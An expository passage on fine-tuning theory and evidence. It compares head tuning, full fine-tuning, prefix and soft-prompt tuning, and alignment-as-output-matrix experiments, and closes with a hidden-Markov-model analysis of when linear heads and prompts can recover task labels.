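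Suppose the input has two coordinates, the right answer is their sum, and pretraining has already found the ideal feature, $B=(1,1)$. The only training example is the input $(1,0)$, with answer 1. Head tuning solves $v\times 1=1$ for the head weight $v$, which gives $v=1$. The model is then right about every input, including $(0,1)$, which is orthogonal to the training input.

Full fine-tuning changes $v$ and the first entry of $B$, called $b$, at the same time. With very small steps, gradient descent keeps $v^2-b^2$ constant, at $-1$ if the head starts at zero. Training stops when $vb=1$, which gives $b\approx1.27$ and $v\approx0.79$. The model now fits the training example exactly, with a head below 1 because $b$ has grown. But the input $(0,1)$ depends on the second entry of $B$, which is still 1, so the output is 0.79 instead of 1.

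Training the head first avoids the problem. It sets $v=1$, which reduces the error on the training example to zero, so a second stage that trains all the parameters has nothing left to correct.

Kumar and colleagues proved that the effect is general in their linear model. If the pretrained features are perfect and the new data include directions missing from the training data, head tuning makes no error on the new data. Under mild conditions, full fine-tuning from a random head makes some error throughout training, so stopping early does not help. Their lower bound on this error increases with the distance between the initial head and the right one. When the pretrained features are imperfect, fine-tuning does better on data like the training set because it can correct them. The proof that training the head before fine-tuning avoids the damage covers only perfect features, for which head tuning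 alone is enough.

They then tested deep networks on ten shifts between training and test data. All ten involve classifying images. In one, the training images are sketches and the test images are photographs, clip art and paintings of the same kinds of object. In another, the training images are satellite pictures of North America and the test images show Africa and Europe. The average accuracies in percent were:

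| Method | Images like the training set | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Head tuning | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Head first, then everything | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Full fine-tuning was 2.2 points more accurate than head tuning on familiar images but 6.9 points less accurate on shifted ones. Head-first training was 9.6 points more accurate than full fine-tuning on the shifted images, with no loss on the familiar ones. Head tuning did better than full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts, and the two exceptions were test sets built to closely imitate the original data. Full fine-tuning's accuracy on the shifted images rose to only 61.3% when its stopping point and learning rate were chosen by accuracy on those same images, compared with 67.1% for head tuning.

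The feature measurements are less clear-cut. On a dataset of animal pictures, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The difference is in the predicted direction but small, presumably because pictures of brown bears and black bears have a lot in common. Head-first training provides stronger support, since it moved the two sets of features by only 0.0011 and 0.0009.

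### Do language models suffer the same damage?

Language models often don't need a randomly initialised head, because they can answer in words through their pretrained one. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, point out that studies reporting good generalisation from fine-tuned language models used this approach, so their results are not directly comparable with Kumar and colleagues'. But keeping the pretrained head does not guarantee good transfer. Boglioni and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune the 30-billion-parameter OPT model on 128 examples of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The model scored 86.0% on a second dataset for the same task and 49.7% on a third, where chance is 50%.

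When a language model gets a new head, training the head first seems to help, as it does with image models. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) found, through theory and experiments, that training the head first reduced feature distortion. It also tended to produce heads with larger weights, which can make the model's predicted probabilities unreliable. Temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by a constant before the softmax, largely corrected this.

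The frozen model does less well when head tuning is compared with full fine-tuning. In *Amplifying, Not Learning*, Smirnov (2026) tested detectors of AI-written text on output from generators absent from the training data. The score is the probability that a detector ranks a random AI text above a random human one, so 0.5 is chance. A linear probe on a frozen encoder scored 0.752 and a fully fine-tuned detector scored 0.831, so the frozen features provided 76% of the fine-tuned detector's margin over chance.

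Smirnov then split the fine-tuned detector's representation into two parts. The part along the direction that already separated AI text from human text before fine-tuning scored between 0.72 and 0.86 on unseen generators. The part that fine-tuning added scored only 0.55 to 0.60. Much of what the detector learned was therefore specific to the generators it was trained on, as the theory of feature distortion would suggest. Full fine-tuning still outperformed the frozen model on four of five architectures when both had the same training data.

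If changing the representations does harm, limiting the change should help. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) fine-tuned the small model Pythia-160M on facts about invented people, cities and countries, then tested it on questions that required combining two of the facts. Penalising changes to the hidden states raised accuracy on people held out from the combined questions from 22.2% to between 24.4% and 29.1%. The paper tested the penalty on the pretraining run that generalised worst out of ten, so the gain may not be typical.

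A frozen model can also be the worse choice under distribution shift. In *Large Decision Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer multiple-choice questions with a letter, with the question and options changing each time. One version trained only the 26 rows of the output matrix that score the letters, about 106,000 parameters. Another used LoRA to train about 40 million. On human-labelled questions from eight sources absent from the training data, the untuned model scored 69.4%, the version with new letter rows 69.5%, and the LoRA version 75.0%. On newly written kinds of decision, the scores were 52.5%, 52.2% and 66.1%, in the same order. The letter-row version scored lower than LoRA even though its training settings were chosen from 120 combinations, while LoRA used one fixed recipe.

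The letter rows probably had little room to improve. "A" stands for something different in every question, so its row can only detect a signal in the hidden state that the first option is right, and pretraining had already fitted the row to that signal. LoRA can improve the computation that produces the signal, and it keeps the original head, so no random head distorts the features. Chen, Zhang and colleagues nevertheless think most of the ability was present before tuning. In an earlier version of the experiment, untuned Qwen models reached between 76% and 97% of their tuned accuracy, and the share rose as model size increased from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. These shares include correct answers the models would have got by guessing.

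### A chat model's behaviour in one matrix

The original output head chooses every token that a model writes, so retraining it can affect much more than a single task. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, used it to study the difference between a base model, fresh from pretraining, and a chat model, which its developer has trained further to give helpful and safe answers. They froze the base model's transformer body and added a trainable matrix $\Delta W$ to its output matrix $W$. Training made the base model's next-token probabilities imitate the chat model's, by minimising

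$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\Big(p_t^{\text{chat}}\,\Big\|\,\mathrm{softmax}\big((W+\Delta W)\,h_t\big)\Big)$$

Here $h_t$ is the base model's final hidden state at position $t$, and $p_t^{\text{chat}}$ is the chat model's distribution over the next token given the same text. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and increases as they differ more. The chat model's probabilities are the only training signal, a choice meant to keep the matrix from learning anything that chat training had not taught.

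For two sizes of LLaMA2, they measured the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the percentage of answers on TruthfulQA that were both true and informative:

| Model | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 3.7 | 34 |
| 7B base with new output matrix | 14.0 | 66 |
| 7B chat | 23.0 | 68 |
| 13B base | 6.6 | 23 |
| 13B base with new output matrix | 22.6 | 55 |
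| 13B chat | 32.4 | 71 |

The matrix reproduced a little over half of the chat model's gain on GSM8K. On TruthfulQA it reproduced nearly all of the gain for the smaller model and two-thirds for the larger. In tests with toxic and dangerous prompts, it eliminated harmful replies as completely as chat training did.

Chen, Perin and colleagues use the term "superficial knowledge" for what the matrix can capture, which they define as knowledge a model can acquire by restyling its tokens, without changing how its layers relate tokens to one another. Deep knowledge is the ability to capture those relations and draw conclusions from them. By this definition, the 9-point gap on GSM8K between the 7B chat model and the base model with a new matrix reflects deep knowledge.

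One of the paper's examples asks for the total cost of 3 dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, 2 dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and 6 dozen cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The base model added the three prices and answered $203. With the new output matrix, it worked step by step, beginning with "To find the total cost", and got the cost of each item right ($204, $160 and $330), but it added them up incorrectly to $894. The chat model wrote much the same solution with the correct total, $694.

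Changing the output matrix cannot teach a model to multiply 6 by 55, so the frozen layers must already have been able to do it, given the right preceding text. Each token the head selects becomes part of the input for the next one, so a few different opening words can change what the frozen layers compute. The measurements fit this explanation, since the base and chat models differed most in roughly the first ten tokens of a reply, and the new matrix removed nearly all of the difference there but less of it later. A head that generates text can therefore have much more influence than one that outputs a single label, because its early choices act as a prompt.

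Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) reject Chen, Perin and colleagues' definition in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They see no reason why superficial knowledge must be linearly readable, and they cite the arguments over probing in support. In the earlier example of sarcastic reviews, the definition would count the reviewer's opinion as deep knowledge because no linear head can recover it, even if a short prompt could bring it out. It would also count as deep anything that is easy to read from a middle layer but hard to read from the last.

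Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose judging superficiality by the length of the shortest program that adapts the model to a given level of performance. Retraining the output matrix is a poor method by that measure. On GSM8K with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, it produced long programs and low accuracy. The matrix has about 411 million numbers, nearly a hundred times as many as the rank-8 LoRA update described earlier. The retrained head's low GSM8K scores are good evidence that some of the chat model's ability is not linearly readable from the base model's last layer, but they do not show that the base model lacked that ability.

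## Training only a soft prompt

A new output head uses hidden states that the frozen layers have already computed. A soft prompt changes what those layers compute, because attention in every layer can draw on the $p$ trained vectors placed before the input.

Prefix tuning trains separate vectors for the first $p$ positions of every layer, replacing whatever the layer below computed there. With 20 positions in the earlier example of a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, it trains 32 × 81,920 = 2,621,440 numbers instead of 81,920. Li and Liang, who introduced the method in *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), found that performance dropped significantly when they trained vectors only at the embedding layer.

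Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, rank these methods by what they can express. Every written prompt has an equivalent soft prompt, made of rows from the embedding table. Every soft prompt has an equivalent prefix, whose deeper vectors are the ones the frozen layers would have computed. Any limit on prefixes therefore also applies to soft prompts and written ones. But some soft prompts have no written equivalent, and some prefixes have no equivalent soft prompt. For example, LLaMA 7B produces 24,426 different continuations when prompted with each of its 32,000 tokens in turn, but an incomplete search over the values of a single soft-prompt vector found 46,812.

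### Catching up with full fine-tuning

Lester and colleagues tested prompt tuning in 2021 on T5, a family of Google models with up to 11 billion parameters, using the eight English-understanding tasks in the SuperGLUE benchmark. Prompt tuning did much worse than full fine-tuning on the smaller models, but the gap shrank as the models grew. At 11 billion parameters, a prompt of 100 vectors matched even full fine-tuning on all the tasks together. The largest model also did well with a single vector, and starting the vectors as random numbers or as the embeddings of real words made little difference. Smaller models were sensitive to both the number of vectors and their starting values.

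The frozen model had to be able to produce the right kind of output. T5's original pretraining teaches the model to fill in passages removed from a text, marking each with a special token, so the model never has to write ordinary text. With this version, prompt tuning on several mid-sized models scored zero on many tasks. The models never learned to output a valid label, and often copied part of the input or wrote nothing. Lester and colleagues improved results at every size by further training the models to continue ordinary text, for 10% as many steps as the original pretraining. Full fine-tuning had worked without this step.

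Later work showed that training the prompt differently could narrow the gap for small models. Vu, Lester and colleagues (2021), in *SPoT*, first trained a prompt on other tasks, then used it as the starting point for the target task. For a T5 model with 220 million parameters, this raised the average SuperGLUE score from 63.1 to 73.2. Longer training accounts for 3.5 points of the gain, since ordinary prompt tuning reached 66.6 with the same number of steps. The model and prompt length stayed the same, so there were better prompts for the frozen model that ordinary training had failed to find.

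SPoT matched or beat full fine-tuning on average SuperGLUE score at every model size. This comparison favours SPoT because its starting prompts were trained on additional labelled data. At 11 billion parameters, however, SPoT also beat full fine-tuning that used the same additional data, by 91.2 to 90.1.

*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that takes both images and text. It adapts Qwen3-VL-8B to find objects in specialised pictures, such as aerial photographs and factory inspections, using ten labelled images for each of twenty datasets. The untuned model's mean average precision, scored from 0 to 100, averages 10.8. Training one to three vectors raises this to 14.2, as does the best of six LoRA ranks, which trains 174.6 million parameters.

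On medical images, the prompts scored 0.0 and the same LoRA scored 0.7, and the paper concludes that the model lacks the relevant knowledge. That is plausible for this model, but a model can score near zero even when its pretraining is useful for the task. Grounding DINO, a specialised object detector, scored 0.4 on the medical images before training and 35.3 after training on the same ten images per dataset, so its pretrained weights were evidently a good starting point.

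### Why a prefix cannot reorder attention within a layer

A prefix has a precise limitation, which Petrov and colleagues derived from the formula for attention. Let $z_{ij}$ be the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$, from the dot product of a query and a key. The softmax turns the scores into weights:

$$A_{ij}=\frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{\sum_r e^{z_{ir}}}$$

A prefix vector with score $z_{is}$ adds one term to the denominator and leaves the numerator alone. If $a_i$ is the share of attention that the prefix takes, the new weight on an input token is

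$$A'_{ij}=\frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{e^{z_{is}}+\sum_r e^{z_{ir}}}=(1-a_i)\,A_{ij}$$

All the input tokens lose the same proportion of their weight, so the ratios between them stay the same. Suppose one attention head at the word "film" gives a weight of 0.6 to "not" and 0.4 to "good". If the prefix takes half the attention, the weights become 0.3 and 0.2. No prefix can make this head attend more to "good" than to "not", but full fine-tuning can, because it changes the query and key matrices and therefore the scores.

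The head's output changes just as simply. If $t_i$ is the original output and $v$ is the prefix vector multiplied by the value matrix, the new output is

$$t'_i=a_i\,v+(1-a_i)\,t_i$$

The prefix moves the output towards a fixed vector, and the input determines only how far. With several prefix vectors, the direction could in principle vary with the input, but in the trained prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined, the division of attention among the prefix positions hardly changed between inputs.

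Later layers are less restricted, because their inputs have changed. Let $H$ be the matrix that combines the second layer's query and key matrices, and ignore the feed-forward layer in between. The score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ in the second layer now includes the term

$$a_i(1-a_j)\,v^{\top}H\,t_j$$

This term depends on the content at position $j$, so it can favour one token over another. For example, adding 1.1 to the score of "good" and nothing to that of "not" triples the weight of "good" relative to "not". If "not" started with a weight of 0.6 and "good" with 0.4, their weights become about 0.33 and 0.67. But the prefix still cannot introduce a new way of comparing positions $i$ and $j$, because the only term that involves the content of both is the original comparison, scaled down.

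Attention patterns in a deep model can therefore change a great deal. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) found large changes even in language models on which prefix tuning performed badly, and argues that the main reason for the poor results is a trade-off rather than the attention limit. A prefix that is long relative to the input takes attention away from the input, while a short prefix before a long input has little influence.

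The position of the trained vectors can also matter. In a model that processes its input from left to right, each position receives information only from earlier ones, so vectors placed before the input cannot respond to it. In the experiments on Qwen3-VL-8B, the model averaged 8.9 on nine of the datasets with no trained vectors and 9.6 with trained vectors in front of the image and the text. Placing the vectors between the image and the text, where they could gather information from the image, raised the average to 12.4.

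### Selecting a skill or learning a new one

Petrov and colleagues tested what the limitation means in practice by training small transformers on simple tasks. A model with one layer and one attention head learned to sort ten digits into ascending order with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort them into descending order with 85% accuracy, whereas training a one-vector prefix gave 0%. When the pretrained model writes its first digit, it attends most to the smallest digits in the input. To sort in descending order, it would have to attend most to the largest, and the prefix cannot reverse the pattern.

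Another one-layer model, with four heads, learned four tasks: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to every digit, and adding two to every digit. The input didn't indicate which task to do, so the model got each one right about a quarter of the time. A prefix trained for one task raised accuracy on it to between 90% and 98%, because the prefix only had to select a procedure the model had already learned.

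A prefix could also combine learned skills. In a 40-layer model with the same pretraining, a ten-vector prefix reached 93% on a task the model had never seen, sorting the digits and then adding one to each. It reached only 1% on a counting task, replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs in the input. The counting task is not especially hard, since rank-1 LoRA learned it with 92% accuracy in a four-layer model. A prefix with the same number of trained parameters scored 0%.

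This LoRA update changed only the feed-forward layers, so, like the prefix, it could affect attention only through the vectors it passed on to later layers. But a changed feed-forward layer can treat different tokens differently, while a prefix moves them all towards the same few vectors. The frozen attention matrices therefore do not fully explain the failure.

These results fit a more general account of prompting. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, treat a network trained on many tasks as a Bayesian predictor, which weighs up the tasks that might have produced the text so far. If $\tau$ stands for a task, $x$ for the input and $s$ for the prompt, its prediction for the output $y$ is

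$$P(y\mid x,s)=\sum_{\tau}P(\tau\mid x,s)\,P(y\mid x,\tau)$$

In this picture, a prompt can change the probability the model assigns to each task, but not the model's predictions given the task. The four-task model starts with a probability of about 1/4 for each task, and the prefix raises one task's probability to nearly 1. If no mixture of the learned tasks gives the right predictions, no prompt can produce them, and the weights have to change.

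This supports treating successful prompt tuning as elicitation, but failure is harder to interpret. Petrov and colleagues suggest that if prefix tuning fails on a task, the model probably lacks a skill the task requires. But training may instead have failed to find a good prefix, as happened with the smaller T5 models before SPoT. The tests with digits also used very small models, and Petrov and colleagues leave open how far their conclusions apply to large ones.

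### Prompts that contain the knowledge

The Bayesian picture describes what prompts do in a network that behaves like a Bayesian predictor. Other networks can use a prompt quite differently. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, built a frozen attention head that can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, given the right prefix. The inputs are vectors of length one. Each prefix vector stores a location $p_k$ and the value $f(p_k)$ that the function should have there, and the head outputs a weighted average of the stored values:

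$$\hat f(x)=\frac{\sum_k e^{\lambda\,x\cdot p_k}\,f(p_k)}{\sum_k e^{\lambda\,x\cdot p_k}}$$

For vectors of length one, a larger dot product means two points are closer together, so the nearest locations get the most weight. The constant $\lambda$ sets how strongly the weight is concentrated on them. Suppose the prefix stores the value 1 at one location and 0 at another. An input near the first location puts 90% of the attention there, so the output is 0.9. If the engineer swaps the two stored values, the same frozen head outputs 0.1 for the same input.

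For functions that turn a sequence of $T$ tokens into another sequence, the construction needs $T+2$ attention layers. Two layers compress the input into a single number, and each of the other $T$ layers looks up one output. Higher accuracy requires only a longer prefix, whereas an earlier proof in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* required more layers. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that a single fixed transformer can compute any computable function if a written prompt describes the computation.

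None of this contradicts the limit on attention ratios. In *Universal In-context Approximation* (Petrov, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes both results, Petrov explains that the construction relies on how the input attends to the prompt and doesn't need to change attention among the input tokens. Petrov had set out to prove that prompting is fundamentally limited by finding two functions that no single transformer could compute with different prompts, but the failure to find them led to the opposite theorem.

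The theorem undermines the inference that the pretrained model already encoded $f$ if only a prompt was trained. The prefix contains everything specific to $f$, and the frozen head only looks it up.

Petrov and colleagues think that pretraining on real data is highly unlikely to produce the weights their construction for sequences requires. But Hsu and Lai's later proof for random networks, described earlier, shows that a one-layer network needs no special weights to use a prompt as a lookup table. The length of the prompt offers better protection. For a function on a sphere of dimension $m$, Petrov and colleagues' upper bound on the length of the prefix grows as

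$$\epsilon^{-(10+14m+4m^2)}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error. At $m=8$, the smallest dimension the theorem covers, halving the error multiplies the bound by $2^{378}$. The true requirement may be far lower. There is also a lower bound, however. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers*, proved that for a transformer with one layer and one head, the number of prompt vectors needed to memorise any given dataset can grow exponentially with the size of the inputs and the precision required.

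The single vector that worked well with the largest T5 has 4,096 numbers. It could hardly store the answers to SuperGLUE's reading-comprehension questions, and stored answers would not cover the new questions in the test data. Most of what the answers required must have come from the frozen model. A prefix with millions of numbers could store more, so it needs a control, which *Probing via Prompting* provides. Its trained prefix barely beat always guessing the most common label on a GPT-2 with random weights, although the same method was the most accurate probe on the pretrained GPT-2. A random network may be able to use some prompt as a lookup table, but ordinary training did not find such a prompt here.

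### Moving a prompt to another model

One way to test whether a trained prompt itself holds knowledge is to train it with one frozen model and insert it into another. If the prompt still works, it carries something that does not depend on the original model. Failure is ambiguous, because models represent information in different ways, and the prompt could contain all the answers in a form the second model cannot use.

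A fairer test includes a translator between the two models, but the translator might then learn the task itself. Su, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing*, dealt with this by testing the translator on tasks absent from its training. They moved prompts from RoBERTa-large, with 330 million parameters, to the 11-billion-parameter T5. The translator, which they call a projector, was a small neural network that converted a whole RoBERTa prompt into a T5 prompt. They trained one projector to make T5 do well on the sentiment of laptop reviews, and another on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy, in percent, was:

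| Task for which RoBERTa's prompt was trained | Random prompt in T5 | Projector trained on laptop reviews | Projector trained on MNLI | Prompt trained on T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of laptop reviews | 19.8 | 80.3 | 19.8 | 76.6 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) | 49.7 | 82.9 | 49.7 | 96.5 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 31.8 | 32.4 | 89.8 | 90.5 |
| The same question, other data (SNLI) | 31.9 | 33.6 | 88.2 | 93.4 |
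| Whether two questions are paraphrases (QQP) | 36.4 | 33.9 | 36.8 | 90.0 |

Each projector worked on tasks similar to the one it was trained on, and did no better than a random prompt on the others. RoBERTa's prompts may contribute little to the successes. A projector trained on MNLI might produce much the same T5 prompt for comparing sentences whatever its input, and that prompt would also work on SNLI. Passing random vectors through the projector would test this. The failures are more informative because they show that learning to convert a prompt for one task did not teach the projector to translate prompts between the models in general.

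Su and colleagues found that a prompt reused within the same model usually worked on other tasks of the same type, but often did no better than random vectors on tasks of a different type. To find out why, they ran each prompt without any input text and recorded which feed-forward neurons in the top three layers had a positive activation at the position where the model answers. They then measured the overlap between prompts on a scale from 0 to 100.

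In T5, prompts trained for the same task from different random starts had an average overlap of 62.0, compared with 46.1 for prompts trained for different tasks. The individual prompt vectors looked almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 4.0% for the same task and 2.1% for different tasks. Very different vectors can therefore have similar effects on the model. This is easier to explain if a prompt activates something in the network than if it records the task in a standard form.

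Neuron overlap also moderately predicted which prompts would transfer to which tasks. Its rank correlation with performance after transfer was 0.50 for RoBERTa and 0.37 for T5, slightly higher than the best measure based on the vectors alone (0.45 and 0.34). Su and colleagues suggest that larger models have more redundancy, so that two prompts can produce the same result through different neurons.

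The 2026 experiments on vision-language models tested prompt transfer without a translator, between two versions of the same model family. Prompts trained on Qwen3-VL-8B raised its average score across the twenty datasets from 10.8 to 14.7, using whichever of two prompt positions scored better on the test data. The same prompts raised the score of the newer Qwen3.5-9B from 9.9 to 10.7 when inserted unchanged, so most of the benefit was specific to the original model.

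Some of what the prompts learned may still have transferred. The trained vectors all started as the embedding of a space character and stayed close to it, so they may have depended on features of the embedding space that the two versions share. But the average gain of 0.8 points comes from single training runs, in a setting where scores varied by 20% to 28% between random starts. The transferred prompts raised scores on thirteen datasets, by an average of 2.9 points, and lowered them on the other seven, by an average of 3.1.

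## A simple model of text in which heads and prompts can be compared

When a head or a prompt fails in a real language model, the failure is hard to interpret, partly because nobody knows the process that produced the text, so there is no exact answer to compare with. Wei and colleagues assumed that a simple process generates the text. Every property of a text then has an exact probability, so they could prove when a linear head is enough and when it needs a prompt.

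### A hidden process that writes the text

The process is a hidden Markov model. It has a fixed number of states, which the reader never sees. At each step it picks its next state at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state, and the new state produces a token at random. These are usually called hidden states, but "latent states" avoids confusion with the unrelated hidden states of a transformer. In a toy model of film reviews, the latent states might be praise and complaint. A writer who is praising tends to go on praising, and is more likely to write "great" than "dull".

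The emission matrix $W$ records how often each state produces each token. It has one row per token and one column per latent state. If $X_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $H_i$ is the latent state there, then

$$W_{xh}=P(X_i=x\mid H_i=h)$$

The pretrained model is an idealised BERT. At each position it outputs the exact probability of every token, given all the other tokens in the text:

$$G_i(x)=P(X_i\mid X_{-i}=x_{-i})$$

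The head reads these probabilities, whereas heads in practice usually read the final hidden state of the transformer, one step earlier.

The label depends on the posterior, which is the probability of each latent state given the text. Let $q$ be the posterior for the state just before the first token, and let $\mu$ be a fixed list of task weights. The label is positive when $\mu^\top q\ge 0$ and negative otherwise. With weights $(1,-1)$, for example, a review is favourable if praise is at least as likely as complaint. The label therefore reflects what an ideal reader could infer, which may differ from the writer's actual state.

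### Recovering the posterior with a linear head

Suppose one token is masked, and let $q$ now be the posterior over the latent state at that position, given the rest of the text. The model's probability for token $x$ is a sum over the states that could have produced it:

$$G_x=\sum_h P(X=x\mid H=h,\text{rest})\,q_h=\sum_h W_{xh}\,q_h$$

The second step holds because, once the state at a position is known, the other tokens say nothing more about the token there. In matrix form, $G=Wq$. If the columns of $W$ are linearly independent, meaning that no column is a combination of the others, some matrix $W^\dagger$ satisfies $W^\dagger W=I$. Then

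$$q=W^\dagger G,\qquad \mu^\top q=(\mu^\top W^\dagger)\,G$$

The row vector $\mu^\top W^\dagger$ is a linear head that computes the task score exactly.

For a numerical example, let the tokens be "great", "film" and "dull", and the latent states praise and complaint:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.1\\0.2&0.3\\0.1&0.6\end{pmatrix},\qquad q=\begin{pmatrix}0.8\\0.2\end{pmatrix},\qquad G=Wq=\begin{pmatrix}0.58\\0.22\\0.20\end{pmatrix}$$

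The first and third rows are enough to recover $q$. Solving $0.7q_1+0.1q_2=0.58$ and $0.1q_1+0.6q_2=0.20$ gives

$$q_1=\frac{0.6\times0.58-0.1\times0.20}{0.41}=0.8,\qquad q_2=\frac{0.7\times0.20-0.1\times0.58}{0.41}=0.2$$

For the task weights $(1,-1)$, the score $q_1-q_2$ has the same sign as $0.7\,G_{\text{great}}-0.8\,G_{\text{dull}}$. The head just compares the probabilities of two telling words.

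The full theorem needs one more step, because the label concerns the state before the text begins. Wei and colleagues put a blank token in front of the text and read the model's prediction for it. The posterior at the blank is the one the task needs, multiplied by a fixed factor for each state, which the head can correct for, and by an overall positive factor, which doesn't affect the sign. This step requires every latent state to be a possible starting state. The theorem also assumes that the process can eventually get from any state to any other and doesn't fall into a fixed cycle.

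### Three states and two tokens

The columns of $W$ cannot be linearly independent if there are more latent states than tokens. Wei and colleagues expect this to be the realistic case, since hidden Markov models predict language better when they have more states.

Suppose the only tokens are "great" and "dull", and there is a third latent state, plot summary, which produces both equally often:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1&0.5\\0.1&0.9&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

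The third column is the average of the other two, so the output for a writer who is certainly summarising the plot is the same as for one who is equally likely to be praising or complaining. Let the task weights be $(1,-2,0)$. Two texts with different posteriors can then have opposite labels but the same output:

| | Posterior | Task score | Output | Posterior without state 3 | New output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
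| First text | (0.6, 0.4, 0) | −0.2 | (0.58, 0.42) | (0.6, 0.4, 0) | (0.58, 0.42) |
| Second text | (0.2, 0, 0.8) | 0.2 | (0.58, 0.42) | (1, 0, 0) | (0.90, 0.10) |

No head, linear or nonlinear, can use the original output to tell the two texts apart. A prompt that rules out the third state changes the second text's posterior to $(1,0,0)$, and the outputs now differ. The two remaining columns are linearly independent, so a linear head can recover the score. The score has the same sign as $1.1\,G_{\text{great}}-1.9\,G_{\text{dull}}$, which is negative for the first text and positive for the second.

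Losing the third state does no harm because its task weight is zero. The prompt raises the second text's score from 0.2 to 1 only by rescaling the remaining probabilities, so the sign stays the same.

### What the prompt must do in the theorem

The prompt in Wei and colleagues' theorem acts less directly than the one in the example, which deletes a state from the posterior. It is a single vector that the model treats as a made-up token at position 1. The vector has one entry for each latent state, which is the probability that the state would produce this token. A blank follows at position 2, where the head reads the output, and the text begins at position 3.

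The prompt can therefore directly exclude states only at position 1, and the process makes one transition before the blank. Suppose praise can lead to praise or complaint but never directly to plot summary. A prompt vector of $(1,0,0)$ guarantees praise at position 1 and so rules out plot summary at position 2. If every state could lead to plot summary, no prompt vector could exclude it. So the theorem requires the states left at position 2 to be exactly those reachable in one step from some set of states. The states left at position 2 must include every state with a nonzero task weight, and their columns of $W$ must be linearly independent.

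The transition also changes the relative weights of the surviving states. If all states are equally likely at the start, and praise leads to praise 75% of the time and to complaint 25% of the time, the first text's posterior becomes about $(0.82, 0.18, 0)$ instead of staying at $(0.6, 0.4, 0)$. The head has to correct for this, for example by using the weights $(1,-6,0)$ in place of $(1,-2,0)$.

In this theorem, the prompt contains no knowledge about any particular text. Its entries can all be 0 or 1, and they only mark which states to keep. The frozen model alone infers the latent state from the words, whereas in the lookup-table constructions the prompt stores the answers. But the result depends on Wei and colleagues' assumption that the frozen model performs exact inference when the made-up token's vector has any entries between 0 and 1, although the model receives only the vectors of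 real tokens during pretraining.

### A memory that does not change

In an ordinary hidden Markov model, each state depends only on the one before it, so the influence of earlier states fades. Real texts have a subject and a tone that persist while the grammar changes from word to word. Wei and colleagues therefore added a memory, a set of cells whose values stay fixed throughout a text. In their example sentence about a cow in a pasture, one cell holds the subject, another the location and a third the sentiment. One part of the latent state selects the cell that the next token draws on, and the other part determines that token's grammatical role. The task is to classify the text by the posterior over the value of a single cell, such as the one for sentiment.

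A linear head reading one position would need an independent column for every combination of memory value and latent state. Articles are enough to make this implausible. The choice between "a" and "the" depends little on meaning, so the columns for an article are much the same whatever the memory contains.

An attention head can ignore the articles. It uses the model's output at every position to select those where the latent state is certain to be an informative one, such as a noun that names the location, and averages the scores it computes there. Since the memory is the same everywhere, one informative position is enough. Only the columns for informative states have to be independent, but combinations of them must also differ from every combination of the remaining columns so that the head can identify informative positions. The guarantee holds only for texts in which the surrounding words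 identify at least one such position with certainty.

Adding a prompt weakens the conditions further. With a single memory cell, the columns must be independent only for memory values with nonzero task weight. The requirement on one-step transitions also disappears, because a memory value that the prompt excludes at the first position cannot return later.

### Simulations with imperfect models

Wei and colleagues tested whether the predictions hold when pretraining is not exact. They trained six-layer transformers similar to BERT on text from randomly generated hidden Markov models, which had 4 to 30 latent states and a vocabulary of 10 tokens. The task had 5,000 labelled examples, each 129 tokens long with the first token masked. One method trained a linear head on the predicted probabilities for the masked token. The other trained a prompt of 20 vectors together with the head.

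Averaged over 20 pretraining runs, the prompt raised accuracy substantially at every number of latent states, especially when there were more states than tokens. The theory predicts this gain for large numbers of states, but with 4 or 8 states the head alone should have been enough, because randomly drawn columns are almost always independent. The prompt probably helped there because the emission probabilities were sharply peaked. Two states that favour the same token then have nearly parallel columns, so small errors in the model's probabilities have a large effect.

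The memory experiments used 4 latent states and 2 to 7 memory values, or 8 to 28 combinations. An attention head was almost 100% accurate at every size, and did better than a linear head on ordinary hidden Markov models of comparable size. This supports the idea that persistent information is easier to recover, but the theorem probably doesn't fully explain the result. With 12 or more randomly drawn columns and only 10 tokens, the informative columns would almost never be separable from the rest, as the theorem requires. A simpler explanation is that all 128 visible tokens depend on the same memory, so the posterior usually puts nearly all its probability on one value, and the head only has to detect which one.

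### When the probabilities are slightly wrong

Suppose praise and complaint have the columns $(0.51, 0.49)$ and $(0.49, 0.51)$. The columns are independent, so the head theorem applies, but recovering the posterior means dividing by 0.02. If the model's probability is 0.01 too high for the first token and 0.01 too low for the second, the estimated probability of praise rises by 0.5. With the columns $(0.9, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 0.9)$, the same error raises it by only 0.0125.

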